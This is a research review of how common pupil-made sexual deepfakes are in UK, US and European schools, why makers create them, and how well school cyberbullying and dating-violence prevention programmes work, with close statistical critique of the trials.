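*Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda, 2026) summarises European surveys, with similarly mixed results. About one in ten UK teachers polled by Teacher Tapp, a survey service for teachers, knew of students at their school making sexually explicit deepfake videos in the previous school year. In an English survey, 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes, which could mean anything from appearing in one to seeing one. In Spain, one in five young people said that someone had used AI to create naked images of them before they turned 18. That is several times Thorn's figure for American teenagers, and the difference seems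 too large for wording alone to explain. It is therefore less certain how many teenagers are victims than how many admit making the images, which is a low share.

Counts of known incidents avoid the problems of self-report but miss most cases. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, worked with the magazine WIRED to map incidents at schools around the world. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* lists 88 incidents in 28 countries at the map's launch, affecting more than 640 children. The true number is larger, partly because many of the news articles behind the map do not say how many pupils were affected. More than 20 million Americans are aged 13 to 17, so if Thorn's 4% is even roughly right, several hundred thousand have been depicted. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimates up to 1.2 million victims in 11 countries, according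 to Indicator.

In autumn 2025, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* reported that the prevalence of AI-made sexual images of classmates was unclear and that the problem did not yet seem to have overwhelmed schools.

Many more teenagers see abusive images than admit to passing them on. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 7% of teenagers had seen a deepfake nude of another young person and a further 13% were not sure, presumably because they could not tell whether a picture was fake. For nude images of any kind, 19% of teenagers had been sent or shown one of somebody their own age without that person's knowledge, but only 3% of all the minors surveyed said they had shared one. One person can share an image with many others, and the question covered only online sharing, so someone who showed an image to others in person could truthfully have answered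 no.

The 3% figure also shows how before-and-after comparisons can mislead. A year earlier, it was 10%. But the question asked whether respondents had *ever* shared such an image, so anyone who had done so by 2024 should still have answered yes in 2025, and eight of the nine year groups in the 2024 survey were still young enough for the 2025 one. The share who had been sent or shown an image hardly moved, from 17% to 16%. Most of the fall must therefore come from differences in who answered, how honestly they answered or how strictly Thorn screened out bots and careless respondents. A school that had introduced lessons between two such surveys could easily have credited the lessons with the fall.

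### Who makes the images, and of whom

In the cases that reach the news, boys make images of girls. *We're utterly ill-prepared to deal with something like this* (Wei, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reviewed press reports from ten American schools. One or more boys had made the images each time, and victims were as young as 12. The incidents on Indicator's map also involve girls and young women.

The surveys do not show this pattern clearly. In Thorn's 2025 survey, 3% of girls and 1% of boys said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. In 2024, it was 1% of girls and 2% of boys. These percentages represent so few teenagers that the reversal is probably due to chance. More surprisingly, boys were more likely than girls to say that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, by 5% to 2% in 2025 and by 10% to 4% among 13- and 14-year-olds in 2024.

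One possible reason is that boys make fake images of each other as jokes and show them to the target, while girls often never learn that images of them exist. Some evidence fits this explanation. A girl interviewed by Ringrose and colleagues knew of one incident in her year, in which pupils had put a boy's face on a naked woman's body. One Australian man in Flynn and colleagues' study had made sexual pictures of male friends for their stag parties and printed some on T-shirts. Another had made them of a friend whom the group already teased for "acting a bit gay". Such images rarely make the news, and adults may not treat them as abuse. A teacher told Ringrose and colleagues that making images of a girl had led to expulsions, whereas abuse between boys was "a laugh".

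The most direct information on young makers comes from 24 people aged 13 to 20 who admitted in Thorn's 2024 survey to making a deepfake nude of someone else. Probably no more than a dozen of them were under 18. Most (62%) had made an image of an adult, and 36% had made one of a minor. About three-quarters had made images of women or girls.

Of the 24 makers, 65% had shared what they made. Thirty per cent had shared it with people at their school, 29% with friends they knew only online and 26% with the person in the picture. Another 27% had never shown it to anyone. These figures are rough, and the margin of error on the 65% runs from about 45% to 80%, but they suggest that a sizeable minority of makers keep the images to themselves.

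### The reasons makers give

Thorn asked the 24 to explain their reasons in their own words. A 14-year-old boy wanted revenge on someone who had bullied him. An 18-year-old woman made an image because someone dared her to. A 15-year-old boy said he did it "Just to see what it would look like. Curiosity basically." An 18-year-old man said he had been sexually aroused and not thinking straight. It seems unlikely that one lesson would have stopped all four, and an account of the victim's distress might even have encouraged the 14-year-old.

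Flynn and colleagues explored motives at greater length, in interviews of 30 minutes to an hour, and identified four: money, curiosity, causing harm and approval from peers. Only victims mentioned money, and four of them described people they had met online who threatened to send fake images to their friends unless they paid. Curiosity came up only in interviews with makers. Victims may not have been able to see that motive, but makers also had a reason to claim it, because it sounds better than wanting to cause harm.

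Much of this curiosity was about the technology. It was most common among makers over 35, one of whom said that not having grown up with such tools made them more tempting. For a 14-year-old today, the tools have no such novelty. The 15-year-old in Thorn's survey wanted to see what a particular person would look like. That seems to be a different kind of curiosity, and it may not fade as the tools become familiar.

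The makers who wanted to cause harm had all targeted a former partner. One man, whose partner had cheated on him, put fake nudes on dating apps under the partner's name. He had thought about getting caught, but instead of stopping, he avoided any source photograph "that could be traced to me". Another man sent images of a former partner to WhatsApp groups at her workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. He told the interviewers that he had known what harm he might do but had felt out of control with anger.

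Peers who approved often praised the maker's skill. One man said his friends were in awe and wanted to know how he had done it. Such praise may be less of a reward among teenagers who all know that an app does the work, but making friends laugh would be as rewarding as before. Seven of the ten makers had also shared real sexual images of people without consent, so a lesson about AI alone would have addressed only part of what they did.

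None of the ten got into legal trouble, though one man's former partner threatened to go to the police and then did not. Police advised one victim who reported the abuse to change her phone number and another to delete the photo. Flynn and colleagues argue that the lack of consequences also made the abuse seem less harmful. However, people facing charges are unlikely to volunteer for such an interview, so the sample may make punishment look rarer than it is.

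The interviewees also differed from schoolchildren in ways that affect what a lesson could do. They were 22 to 53 years old, averaging 37, and a recruitment company found them in its database. Several had abused people they had slept with or worked with. A pupil's victim is more likely to be a classmate, whose friends will recognise the picture and whose school can telephone the pupil's parents. A pupil who shares an image is therefore probably more likely to be discovered than these adults were. The same range of motives may apply to teenagers, but not in the same proportions.

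### Whether makers know the law and the harm

Consequence education should work well if pupils make these images because they do not know that doing so is illegal or hurtful. Thorn's 2024 survey is the best available test of what they know. Among teenagers, 78% said it was illegal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor, 20% thought it was legal and 2% said it depended. Boys and girls were equally likely to think it was legal. Among those aged 18 to 20, 16% thought it was legal.

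Teenagers gave almost the same answers about images of adults, with 21% thinking that a minor could legally make one. Some of them may have been right, because at the time no US federal law made it a crime to create a deepfake nude of an adult, and state laws varied. In effect, teenagers tended to assume that the law was stricter than it was.

It is possible to work out roughly how much teaching the law could achieve. Suppose that 20% of pupils think making an image is legal and that they are k times as likely to make one as pupils who know it is a crime. Suppose also that a lesson corrects every mistaken pupil, who then behaves like the rest. The number of makers falls by

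0.2 × (k − 1) / [1 + 0.2 × (k − 1)]

If pupils who wrongly believe the act is legal are twice as likely as other pupils to make images (k = 2), the lesson prevents 17% of cases. If they are five times as likely, it prevents 44%. It prevents more than half only if they are over six times as likely. These estimates are generous, because no lesson reaches everyone and some pupils may believe the act is legal because they have already done it.

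Nobody seems to have measured k. Thorn does not report how many of the 24 makers knew the law, and 24 people would be too few for a reliable estimate. Even if 40% of them had thought that making the images was legal, the margin of error would run from about 20%, which is the rate among teenagers in general, to about 60%. Flynn and colleagues asked their interviewees whether they had known that the police could charge them, but the article does not include the answers.

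Most young people also say that they understand the harm. In Thorn's survey, 84% of respondents believed that deepfake nudes hurt the person shown. When this group explained why in their own words, 31% described emotional or psychological damage, 30% described damage to reputation, and a quarter said that other people would believe the picture was real. A lesson would make much the same points. Boys and girls differed most at ages 13 and 14, when 90% of girls but 82% of boys saw harm. That leaves room for teaching, particularly among younger boys, but it does not suggest that pupils in general do not understand the problem.

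Adults who deal with these cases tend to see more ignorance than the surveys show. Indicator describes boys who seem unaware of the harm they can cause. Most of the teachers whom Wei and colleagues interviewed stressed that children may not understand the consequences of their actions. Questionnaires may miss some of this ignorance, since a boy can tick "harmful" without thinking about how an image would affect a particular girl. But a pupil in trouble also has good reason to tell an adult that he did not realise it would cause harm.

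Pupils' messages to each other are less open to that suspicion. 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* describes a case in Radnor, Pennsylvania, where a boy in his first year of high school allegedly made sexual images of five girls. He told friends on Snapchat that his parents had taken his phone because of an app. When one asked what he had admitted, he said he had told his parents only about the money he spent. The friend answered that he would be dead if his parents found out what he had been doing. One of the girls later texted her mother that the boys were defending him and denying they had seen anything.

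These boys evidently expected serious trouble at home. The messages do not show whether they knew that Pennsylvania had made malicious deepfakes a crime in 2024, or whether they had thought about the girls. One case cannot show what is typical, but here knowing that adults would be furious was not enough to stop them. The boy hid what he had done, and the girl said his friends helped him.

Knowledge of the technology is patchier. Ringrose and colleagues interviewed four girls from two independent schools who were on the student advisory group of a sexual violence charity, which had trained them on gender issues. Even so, when the interviewer raised generative AI, they thought first of ChatGPT and homework, and they confused deepfakes with leaked photographs. One said of the tools, "I don't know exactly what it can do". Other pupils may well know less, though those most interested in making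 images may know much more, and this study included no boys.

### What teachers report and how they would punish it

In July and August 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed the 17 teachers, who worked in middle and high schools in ten American states. Twelve came through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and five through the researchers' own contacts. None knew of a case at their school, although one suspected it was already happening, and most expected the problem to grow. They suggested better ways to report incidents, more attention to consent in sex education and updated technology policies. They disagreed about what should happen to a student who makes an image.

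These 17 answers don't show that cases were rare. If one teacher in ten knows of a case, as in the British poll, there is about a 17% chance (0.9^17) that 17 teachers picked at random would include none who did. Even if the sample had been random, the result would be compatible with up to 16% of all teachers knowing of one. Interviews on this scale are better at revealing which views exist. An opinion held by a fifth of teachers would almost certainly come up at least once in 17 random interviews, but a survey would be needed to tell whether a fifth or half of teachers hold it.

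The six British teachers in the study by Ringrose and colleagues, each from a different school, had seen more cases. One principal said that society overestimates how skilled young people are with AI, then described several incidents at his school in which pupils had put classmates' faces on pornographic images. One girl of about 12 to 14 had stopped coming to school after an image of her spread widely. Another teacher recalled three boys in the sixth form (ages 16 to 18) who had made and shared a sexual video of a female student. The school struggled to work out which of them had made it and which had only shared it.

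The teachers disagreed about punishment as sharply as the Americans did. The principal had suspended pupils or taken away their free time, but had never permanently excluded anyone for distributing a deepfake. He preferred to sit down with the pupil and explain why the act was wrong and how it made others feel. A teacher at another school said her school had a clear policy of going straight to the police, and that a deepfake of a member of staff would mean permanent exclusion. A third worried that police officers who speak to pupils can be "a little bit scary and a little bit shouty", which she thought was the wrong message for anxious children.

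There are too few teachers here to tell which approach is more common. The disagreement matters for consequence education because a lesson about school discipline has to describe what the school will really do. A warning of expulsion would have been accurate at one of these schools but false at another, where pupils would find that out the first time somebody was caught.

Some schools may hesitate to teach the subject at all. One of the British teachers felt that her school's leaders limited what she could say about deepfakes because they feared that pupils who heard about the tools would "go and use it". Among the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, 71% had learned of the tools through social media, 53% through a search engine and a quarter through a direct link from someone. School lessons were not among the listed answers, but none of the 24 chose "other".

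## Trials of school programmes against cyberbullying

Researchers have been testing school programmes against cyberbullying since the mid-2000s, long before teenagers could make sexual deepfakes on their phones. Cyberbullying is aggression through phones or the internet, and many definitions require it to be intentional and repeated, so posting one fake nude of a classmate might not count. But Kasturiratna, Hartanto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Umbrella review of meta-analyses on the risk factors, protective factors, consequences* that other people can continue the harm by sharing a single image, even if the person who posted it does nothing more. The trials are therefore a reasonable guide to how far lessons can change what pupils do to each other online, although much of what they measured, such as insults and exclusion, was milder.

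### The average effect

For *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration*, Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter (2020) looked for every controlled study that had measured cyberbullying among school pupils, including studies of general programmes against bullying or violence. The journal version (2022) combines 50 studies with 45,371 participants. On average, the programmes reduced both perpetration (g = −0.18 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.28 to −0.09) and victimisation (g = −0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.21 to −0.05).

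A common conversion turns g into an odds ratio, and from there into numbers of pupils:

odds ratio ≈ e^(g × π / √3)

For perpetration this gives an odds ratio of about 0.72, which the table applies to three different starting rates.

| Pupils per 100 who would cyberbully without a programme | With a programme of average effect | Range implied by the confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.3 | 13.1 to 17.5 |
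| 10 | 7.4 | 6.3 to 8.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

The rate in the last row is close to the share of American teenagers who told Thorn in 2025 that they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. At that rate, an effect of this size would stop about one pupil in 200. The conversion assumes that scores are spread smoothly, which is hard to check. *Categorical Data in the Evaluation of School-Based Cyberbullying Prevention Programs* (Antivilo-Bruna and Patino-Alonso, 2026) examined eight recent studies, none of which included a table showing how many pupils gave each answer.

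The effects also varied widely between studies. In their 2020 report, Polanin and colleagues estimated an average effect of −0.19 and a variance of the true effects (τ²) of 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% lie between −0.67 and +0.29, and in about a fifth of cases the programme makes cyberbullying worse. Some of this variation probably comes from differences in questionnaires and pupils, so the programmes themselves may differ less than these figures suggest.

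Only 27 of the 50 studies assigned pupils, classes or schools at random. On average, 22 weeks passed between measurements, and in many studies the programme took up much of that time. Only eight of the 44 studies of perpetration included a later follow-up. Their average effect was −0.18, the same as the average straight after the programmes, but researchers may be more likely to go back to a school where their programme seemed to work. *What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* (Kovalenko, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) examined 40 reviews of programmes against bullying and other violence and found that effects usually shrank at follow-up. It rated 37 of those reviews as critically low in quality.

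### How other reviews compare

*Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization* (Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington, 2021) combined 100 evaluations of programmes against face-to-face bullying and excluded those aimed at cyberbullying. It estimates that programmes reduce perpetration by 18–19% and victimisation by 15–16%. The odds ratios are 1.31 and 1.24, where numbers above 1 favour the programme. On the scale that Polanin and colleagues used, these are about −0.15 and −0.12. Here too the results varied more between studies than chance would explain.

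*School-Based Intervention on Cyberbullying-Related Outcomes* (Shi, Lau and colleagues, 2025) included only randomised trials. It covered 44 trials with 65,707 participants in 15 countries, which is more pupils than Polanin's review but not more studies. *Addressing cyberbullying in adolescents* (Kurnaz and Koçtürk, 2025) combined 30 studies and found much larger effects than any other review.

| Review | Studies | Perpetration (g) | Victimisation (g) |
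|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffney and colleagues (face-to-face bullying, converted) | 100 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Polanin and colleagues | 50 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Shi and colleagues (randomised trials only) | 44 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Kurnaz and Koçtürk | 30 | −0.45 | −0.33 |

Kurnaz and Koçtürk found larger effects in studies without random assignment, which may partly explain their high averages. However, *The Dosage, Context, and Modality of Interventions to Prevent Cyberbullying Perpetration* (2021) mentions an earlier meta-analysis in which randomised trials showed the larger effects. An effect of about −0.15 still seems the safest estimate because Shi and colleagues got it from randomised trials alone, though they rated the certainty of their evidence as low to very low.

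All four reviews found that programmes reduce cyberbullying a little, and perpetration more than victimisation. Shi and colleagues also found a small gain in knowledge but no meaningful change in attitudes, awareness or bystander involvement. This doesn't fit well with the idea that lessons work by changing what pupils think of cyberbullying. Either the questionnaires failed to detect a change in attitudes, or the programmes worked in some other way.

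### What the programmes teach

Few of these programmes resemble a warning about penalties. Prev@cib, a Spanish programme against bullying and cyberbullying, consists of ten one-hour sessions. *Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying* (Ortega-Barón, Buelga and colleagues, 2019) lists them all.

| Part | Sessions | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 1. My life is a display window; 2. Bullying and cyberbullying; 3. Sexting and grooming; 4. Cyber-protection | Recognising risks and staying safe online |
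| Awareness | 5. Consequences and we are all responsible; 6. What if you were the victim? | Understanding the harm |
| Involvement | 7. What to do when faced with bullying?; 8. (Cyber)helpers; 9. I like myself, I like you; 10. No more bullying | Getting all pupils to help stop it |

Only session 5 of Prev@cib has consequences in its title, and that session also covers the idea that everyone is responsible. It belongs to a part of the programme that is mainly about the harm bullying does. Prev@cib does teach the legal consequences, but even if they filled all of session 5, nine of the programme's ten hours would be about something else.

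Ortega-Barón and colleagues tested the programme on 660 pupils aged 12 to 17 at four schools in Valencia. They scored cyberbullying from 1 (never) to 5. Over the school year, the average score fell from 1.21 to 1.14 in the programme group and from 1.24 to 1.23 in the comparison group. The programme group's average fell by 0.06 points more, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is close to the average effect Polanin and colleagues found.

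KiVa, a Finnish anti-bullying programme, includes lessons on emotions, group pressure and ways to support a victim. It also has a team of staff who talk to the pupils involved when a case comes to light. A trial of KiVa therefore tests the lessons and the staff response together. Pupils who bully in a KiVa school have reason to expect that an adult will step in, which may make being caught seem more certain even if no teacher mentions a penalty.

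Media Heroes, a German programme, is closer to consequence education. It teaches the risks and legal consequences of cyberbullying, but it also includes empathy exercises and practice in defending victims. Schools can run it over about ten weeks or in a single day.

All three programmes put much of their effort into bystanders, the pupils who witness bullying. In *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*, Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies of such programmes, eight of them on KiVa. The programmes cut the share of pupils who bullied others face to face by about a quarter. For cyberbullying, Bezerra and colleagues could combine only two studies, one of them on KiVa, with 14,101 participants in total. The estimated fall was 7%, but the confidence interval ran from a 39% fall to a 40% rise. Bystander programmes may work better face to face than online,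 where there may be nobody else present when a pupil presses send, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

### Which parts of a programme work

Reviewers usually investigate which parts of a programme matter with a moderator analysis, which compares the results of studies that differ in some feature. Polanin and colleagues tested six features: the country, whether the programme targeted cyberbullying, when the researchers measured the outcome, how they recorded it, the share of boys, and the share of non-white pupils. None made a statistically significant difference to the programmes' effect on cyberbullying. Because none of the six concerned the content of individual lessons, the analysis could not have shown whether teaching about punishment helps.

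The 2020 report nevertheless advises schools to use programmes aimed specifically at cyberbullying, because only those had a statistically significant effect. Their average effect on perpetration was −0.20, compared with −0.15 for other programmes, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.61). The classification is also questionable. KiVa and Austria's ViSC are similar general anti-bullying programmes, yet Polanin and colleagues counted two KiVa studies as targeting cyberbullying and put a ViSC trial in the other group.

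The most favourable result for punishment comes from a meta-analysis of 44 anti-bullying programmes that Kovalenko and colleagues describe. Programmes with disciplinary methods, such as firm sanctions, serious talks with bullies and loss of privileges, were associated with larger falls in bullying. But staff use these methods on pupils who have bullied someone, which is quite different from teaching pupils about possible penalties, particularly in a school that seldom imposes them. Schools that discipline bullies firmly may also supervise pupils more closely or take bullying more seriously in general, and either could explain the result.

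This problem affects every moderator analysis, even when all the studies are randomised, because pupils are assigned to programmes at random but lessons on the law are not. Suppose ten programmes cover the law and all last more than 15 hours, while the programmes without it last three. If the first group does better, the reason could be the law lesson, the extra hours or the sort of school that can find 15 hours. Length does seem to matter. Kurnaz and Koçtürk found that longer programmes reduced perpetration more, and Shi and colleagues found larger effects in programmes with at least five hours of teaching. The Common Sense lesson on deepfake nudes takes 45 minutes, well short of that.

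Reviews can also produce chance findings. A reviewer who tests ten features that make no difference has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of finding at least one that looks significant. In its summary of the Polanin project, the American Institutes for Research reports that cyberbullying programmes did more to encourage bystanders to step in when they included an empathy exercise. That analysis included only nine studies, and the overall effect on bystanders was not significant (g = 0.29, p = 0.07). The result is therefore weak evidence for empathy exercises, although they may well help.

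A moderator analysis can suggest which programme components to test next. *Development and evaluation of a school-based bullying prevention program (Bullying&You)* is the protocol for a cluster-randomised trial meant to test specific components directly.

### Whether older pupils benefit

The average age in the studies that Polanin and colleagues reviewed was 13. The psychologist David Yeager and colleagues argued in *Declines in Efficacy of Anti-Bullying Programs Among Older Adolescents* (2015) that anti-bullying programmes stop working at about this age. They found that programmes reduced bullying up to seventh grade (ages 12 to 13) but had an average effect of zero from eighth grade onwards.

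Earlier reviewers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion by comparing trials among older pupils with trials among younger ones. Yeager and colleagues objected that programmes for teenagers differ in many ways from programmes for young children. If high schools tend to use longer programmes, for example, older pupils may benefit more because of the extra hours rather than their age. The team therefore compared older and younger pupils within the same trial, where everyone had much the same programme and answered the same questions.

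They offered three explanations for the decline. First, bullying changes form as children grow up, from hitting and name-calling to rumours and exclusion, which are harder for teachers to see and to describe in a lesson. Second, its causes change. A seven-year-old may hit others for lack of self-control or social skills, whereas a 15-year-old who humiliates a classmate may be socially skilled and gain status from it, so training in social skills doesn't address the cause. Third, older teenagers care more about making their own decisions, and many resent adults telling them how to behave or repeating what they already know. The last two explanations would apply fairly well to sexual deepfakes, because some makers want to impress their friends and most teenagers already say that the images are illegal and harmful.

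Later evidence partly supports Yeager and colleagues. *What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?* pooled data on individual pupils from several trials. Bullying fell more among children under 12 than among older pupils, which is consistent with the benefit declining with age but does not show that it disappears at 13. The effects did not differ detectably by pupils' gender, ethnic majority or minority status, family wealth, or how much they had bullied others beforehand.

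Other results suggest that programmes can work with older students. Bezerra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which programmes increased defending of victims more among high school students (an effect of 0.43) than among younger pupils (0.14). But this compares different trials, a method Yeager and colleagues criticised, and defending victims is a different outcome from bullying less. Kovalenko and colleagues also found that some individual programmes had reduced bullying among students aged 15 and over, while several others had mixed or harmful results, which is compatible with an average effect of zero.

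Programmes may also seem less effective with older pupils because these pupils admit to less bullying at the start, which leaves their scores less room to fall. Yeager and colleagues drew largely on trials of programmes against face-to-face bullying, so the age pattern could be different for online abuse.

Programmes probably work better with younger children, but the evidence for a sharp cut-off at 13 is weaker. If there is one, it is a problem for schools, because Common Sense wrote its lesson on altered images for eighth grade, the first year in which Yeager and colleagues found no average benefit.

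### Why the true effects may be smaller

Nearly all these results come from pupils' reports about themselves. Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that the programmes may have changed what pupils report rather than what they do. A little dishonesty could produce the average effect. Suppose that 10 in every 100 pupils cyberbully others, with or without a programme. If the lessons lead a quarter of them to deny it, the survey will show 7.5 cyberbullies per 100, almost exactly the fall that Polanin and colleagues found.

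Victims' reports are a partial check on whether pupils hide their own bullying. All four reviews found a smaller effect on victimisation than on perpetration, as would be expected if some pupils hid what they did. But the differences are small and could have other causes. Victims may report more after a programme, and some are abused by people outside the school. The Prev@cib trial found the opposite pattern, with a larger effect on victimisation (about −0.27) than on perpetration.

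The review by Shi and colleagues found no change in attitudes, which also counts somewhat against the idea that pupils were simply giving the answers adults wanted. If pupils had been trying to please their teachers, their reported attitudes should have improved too, because ticking "bullying is wrong" is even easier than denying having bullied someone.

Often the people who test a programme also designed it. They may teach it with more care and enthusiasm than an ordinary school would, and they make many small decisions about the analysis. The Prev@cib trial illustrates several of these difficulties:

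- Four researchers taught the programme alongside 13 teachers, and at least one researcher was in the room while pupils filled in the questionnaires.
- Ortega-Barón and colleagues excluded pupils who had missed more than one session. Only the programme group had sessions to miss, and pupils who skip school may be more aggressive than average.
- The final questionnaire, in May, asked about the previous 12 months. The lessons began in October, so about five of those months came before the programme.
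- The article reports that the programme explained 5% of the variation in cyberbullying (η² = 0.05). Its own test statistic and sample size imply about 1%.
- The analysis treated pupils as independent, although they came from 35 classes.

The clustering of pupils within classes could change the conclusion. With about 19 pupils per class and only 2% of the variation between classes, the design effect is 1.36. The test statistic for cyberbullying would fall from 4.67 to about 3.4, below the 3.9 needed for statistical significance. The result for victimisation would still be significant. Ortega-Barón and colleagues acknowledge the clustering and recommend that future studies allow for it.

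Trials that find no effect may also never reach a journal. Polanin and colleagues searched unusually hard for such trials. Twelve of the 50 studies in their review were unpublished, and they emailed 600 researchers who had tested programmes against violence or bullying to ask whether they had measured cyberbullying without reporting it. Seventy-five replied, which led to three more studies. If the other 525 had unreported results at the same rate, about 21 studies would still be missing. Even if all of those had found no effect and were given the same weight as the studies in the review, the average effect on perpetration would shrink only from −0.18 to about −0.12. Gaffney and colleagues also judged publication bias unlikely in their review. Missing studies are therefore probably a smaller problem than inaccurate answers from pupils.

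## Trials of school programmes against dating violence and sexual harassment

Making a fake nude of a classmate is a sexual act against someone who has not agreed to it, so programmes against dating violence and sexual harassment may be a better guide than cyberbullying programmes to what lessons can do about such images. Dating violence is physical, sexual or emotional abuse between teenagers who are or were going out together. Sexual harassment includes unwanted sexual comments, touching, rumours and pictures, and any pupil can do it to any other. Most AI-made images of classmates are closer to harassment, because the maker and the victim need not have been a couple, but most of the trials concern dating violence.

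### The average effect

*Efficacy of Interventions to Prevent Physical and Sexual Dating Violence Among Adolescents* (Piolanti and Foran, 2021) combined 18 randomised trials with 22,781 adolescents. All but one of the trials took place in North America. Thirteen of the programmes ran in schools, and they lasted from one day to two years. The combined odds ratio for committing or suffering physical or sexual dating violence was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.89). That corresponds to a g of about −0.14, close to the effect of programmes against cyberbullying.

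| Outcome | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence, committed | 13 | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.92) |
| Physical violence, suffered | 10 | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| Sexual violence, committed | 6 | 0.88 (0.76 to 1.02) |
| Sexual violence, suffered | 4 | 0.88 (0.71 to 1.08) |

If 10 in every 100 teenagers would otherwise be sexually violent towards a partner, an odds ratio of 0.88 lowers that number to 8.9, with a confidence interval from 7.8 to 10.2. The programmes may therefore have prevented about one case in nine, or none. Piolanti and Foran suggest that sexual violence may be harder to prevent than physical violence. Their figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because few trials measured sexual violence and the difference between the odds ratios for physical violence (0.74) and sexual violence (0.88) could easily be due to chance (p is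 about 0.2 if the two estimates are independent).

The overall figure is probably a little too favourable. Piolanti and Foran found signs of publication bias for every outcome and estimated that one to four trials were missing for each, though correcting for this did not overturn the main result. Eight of the 18 trials had a high risk of bias from missing data, which would make a programme look more effective than it was if violent pupils dropped out of the programme group more often than out of the comparison group. Only five research teams had registered an analysis plan in advance, so the others could have chosen which results to emphasise.

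The effects also seem to fade, since they were smaller in trials with longer follow-up (p = 0.03). Neither the number of sessions nor the length of the programme made a detectable difference, although longer programmes did better in the cyberbullying reviews.

### Age, parents and earlier violence

Piolanti and Foran also compared groups of trials with each other, and three of the comparisons produced significant differences.

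| What differed | Larger effect (odds ratio) | Smaller effect (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of participants | Over 15: 0.65 | Under 15: 0.85 |
| Parents | Took an active part: 0.65 | Did not: 0.86 |
| Who received the programme | High-risk teenagers, such as those with a history of violence: 0.61 | Everyone: 0.84 |

An ordinary school lesson is given to all students and doesn't involve parents, so an odds ratio of about 0.85 is a better guide to its effect than the overall 0.78.

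The result for age is the opposite of what Yeager and colleagues found for bullying, where the benefit disappeared at about 13. One reason could be that a programme cannot prevent dating violence among pupils who have not yet dated. Piolanti and Foran point out that dating violence becomes more common between the ages of 13 and 17.

However, the trials with older participants also differed in other ways. Of the six trials that reported an average age above 15, four took place outside schools, for instance in a health department or a child protection service, and a fifth enrolled only girls. All five trials that reported an average age below 15 took place in schools. The larger effect among older participants could therefore come from the setting or the kind of teenager involved.

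Tests of a single programme at two ages are more informative. *A 10 year (2011-2021) systematic review of teen dating violence prevention programs* (Quinones and Navarro, 2022) describes results for Coaching Boys into Men, an American programme for male athletes. Among 1,520 athletes aged 14 to 18, the programme reduced dating abuse, sexual harassment and sexual assault. Among 973 athletes aged 11 to 13, it had no significant effect on any of the three. The younger group was smaller and probably had less abuse to prevent, so the programme may have helped them a little too. But the result for the older boys is a good reason to keep trying prevention programmes with teenagers aged 14 and over.

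### Knowledge, attitudes and behaviour

The UK government's *What works to reduce violence against women and girls* (2025) summarises 18 reviews of healthy relationships programmes. It reports strong evidence that the programmes improve knowledge (seven reviews) and attitudes (ten reviews). It rates the evidence on the abuse that pupils commit (16 reviews) or suffer (13 reviews) as mixed, meaning that some studies found a benefit and others found none. In two studies from one of the reviews, attitudes got worse, which the government describes as a possible backlash.

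"Strong" here means that several studies found an improvement, not that the improvement was large. In *A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Interventions Aimed to Prevent or Reduce Violence*, De La Rue, Polanin and colleagues (2017) pooled 23 studies and found improvements in knowledge (g = 0.22) and attitudes (g = 0.14), but no significant effect on perpetration or victimisation. According to Quinones and Navarro, only five of the 23 studies had measured behaviour, so the meta-analysis could easily have missed a small fall in violence.

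An effect of 0.14 on attitudes is no bigger than the effect on dating violence that Piolanti and Foran later found. Programmes may therefore seem to change attitudes more than behaviour partly because effects on acts that only a minority commit are harder to detect.

Individual trials also show a gap between changes in attitudes or skills and changes in behaviour. Dat-e Adolescence, a programme tested on 1,764 pupils in Europe, weakened their belief in myths about romantic love and improved their control of anger, but six months later the researchers found no change in physical, psychological or online aggression towards partners. In an earlier trial of Coaching Boys into Men, with 1,513 athletes, the boys committed less dating abuse after a year and were less likely to respond to other boys' abuse by, for example, laughing at it. Their attitudes to gender equality and their ability to recognise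 abuse had not changed significantly.

Attitudes and behaviour can also change at different times, so a trial's findings can depend on how long it follows pupils. Safe Dates, an American programme for pupils of about 13 to 15, consists of ten lessons, a play and a poster contest. *Experimental Evaluation of Gender Violence/Harassment Prevention Programs in Middle Schools* (Taylor, Stein and colleagues, 2008) summarises its results over four years. One month after the programme, pupils committed less psychological abuse and less sexual violence. After a year, these effects had gone, although pupils still had healthier beliefs about dating violence and better skills for handling conflict. After four years, participants reported less physical and sexual violence than non-participants.

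The UK government cites a review of 68 randomised trials in which only a third of the programmes reduced dating violence or gender-based violence. The description matches a 2022 review by Rizzo, Orr and colleagues, *Exploring the activities and target audiences of school-based violence prevention programs*, which covered 76 programmes in 68 studies. They counted a programme as successful if it significantly reduced any type of dating or gender-based violence, whether committed or suffered.

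The number of trials that find a significant effect depends heavily on their size. The median trial in the review by Rizzo and colleagues had 839 participants. If 20% of the comparison group commit dating violence and the programme's true odds ratio is 0.78, then 16.3% of the programme group do. A trial with 420 pupils in each group would detect a significant fall only about 28% of the time, and clustering would lower that figure. A success rate of a third is therefore roughly what would be expected if every programme had the same modest effect, but it would also fit a few programmes working well and the rest doing nothing.

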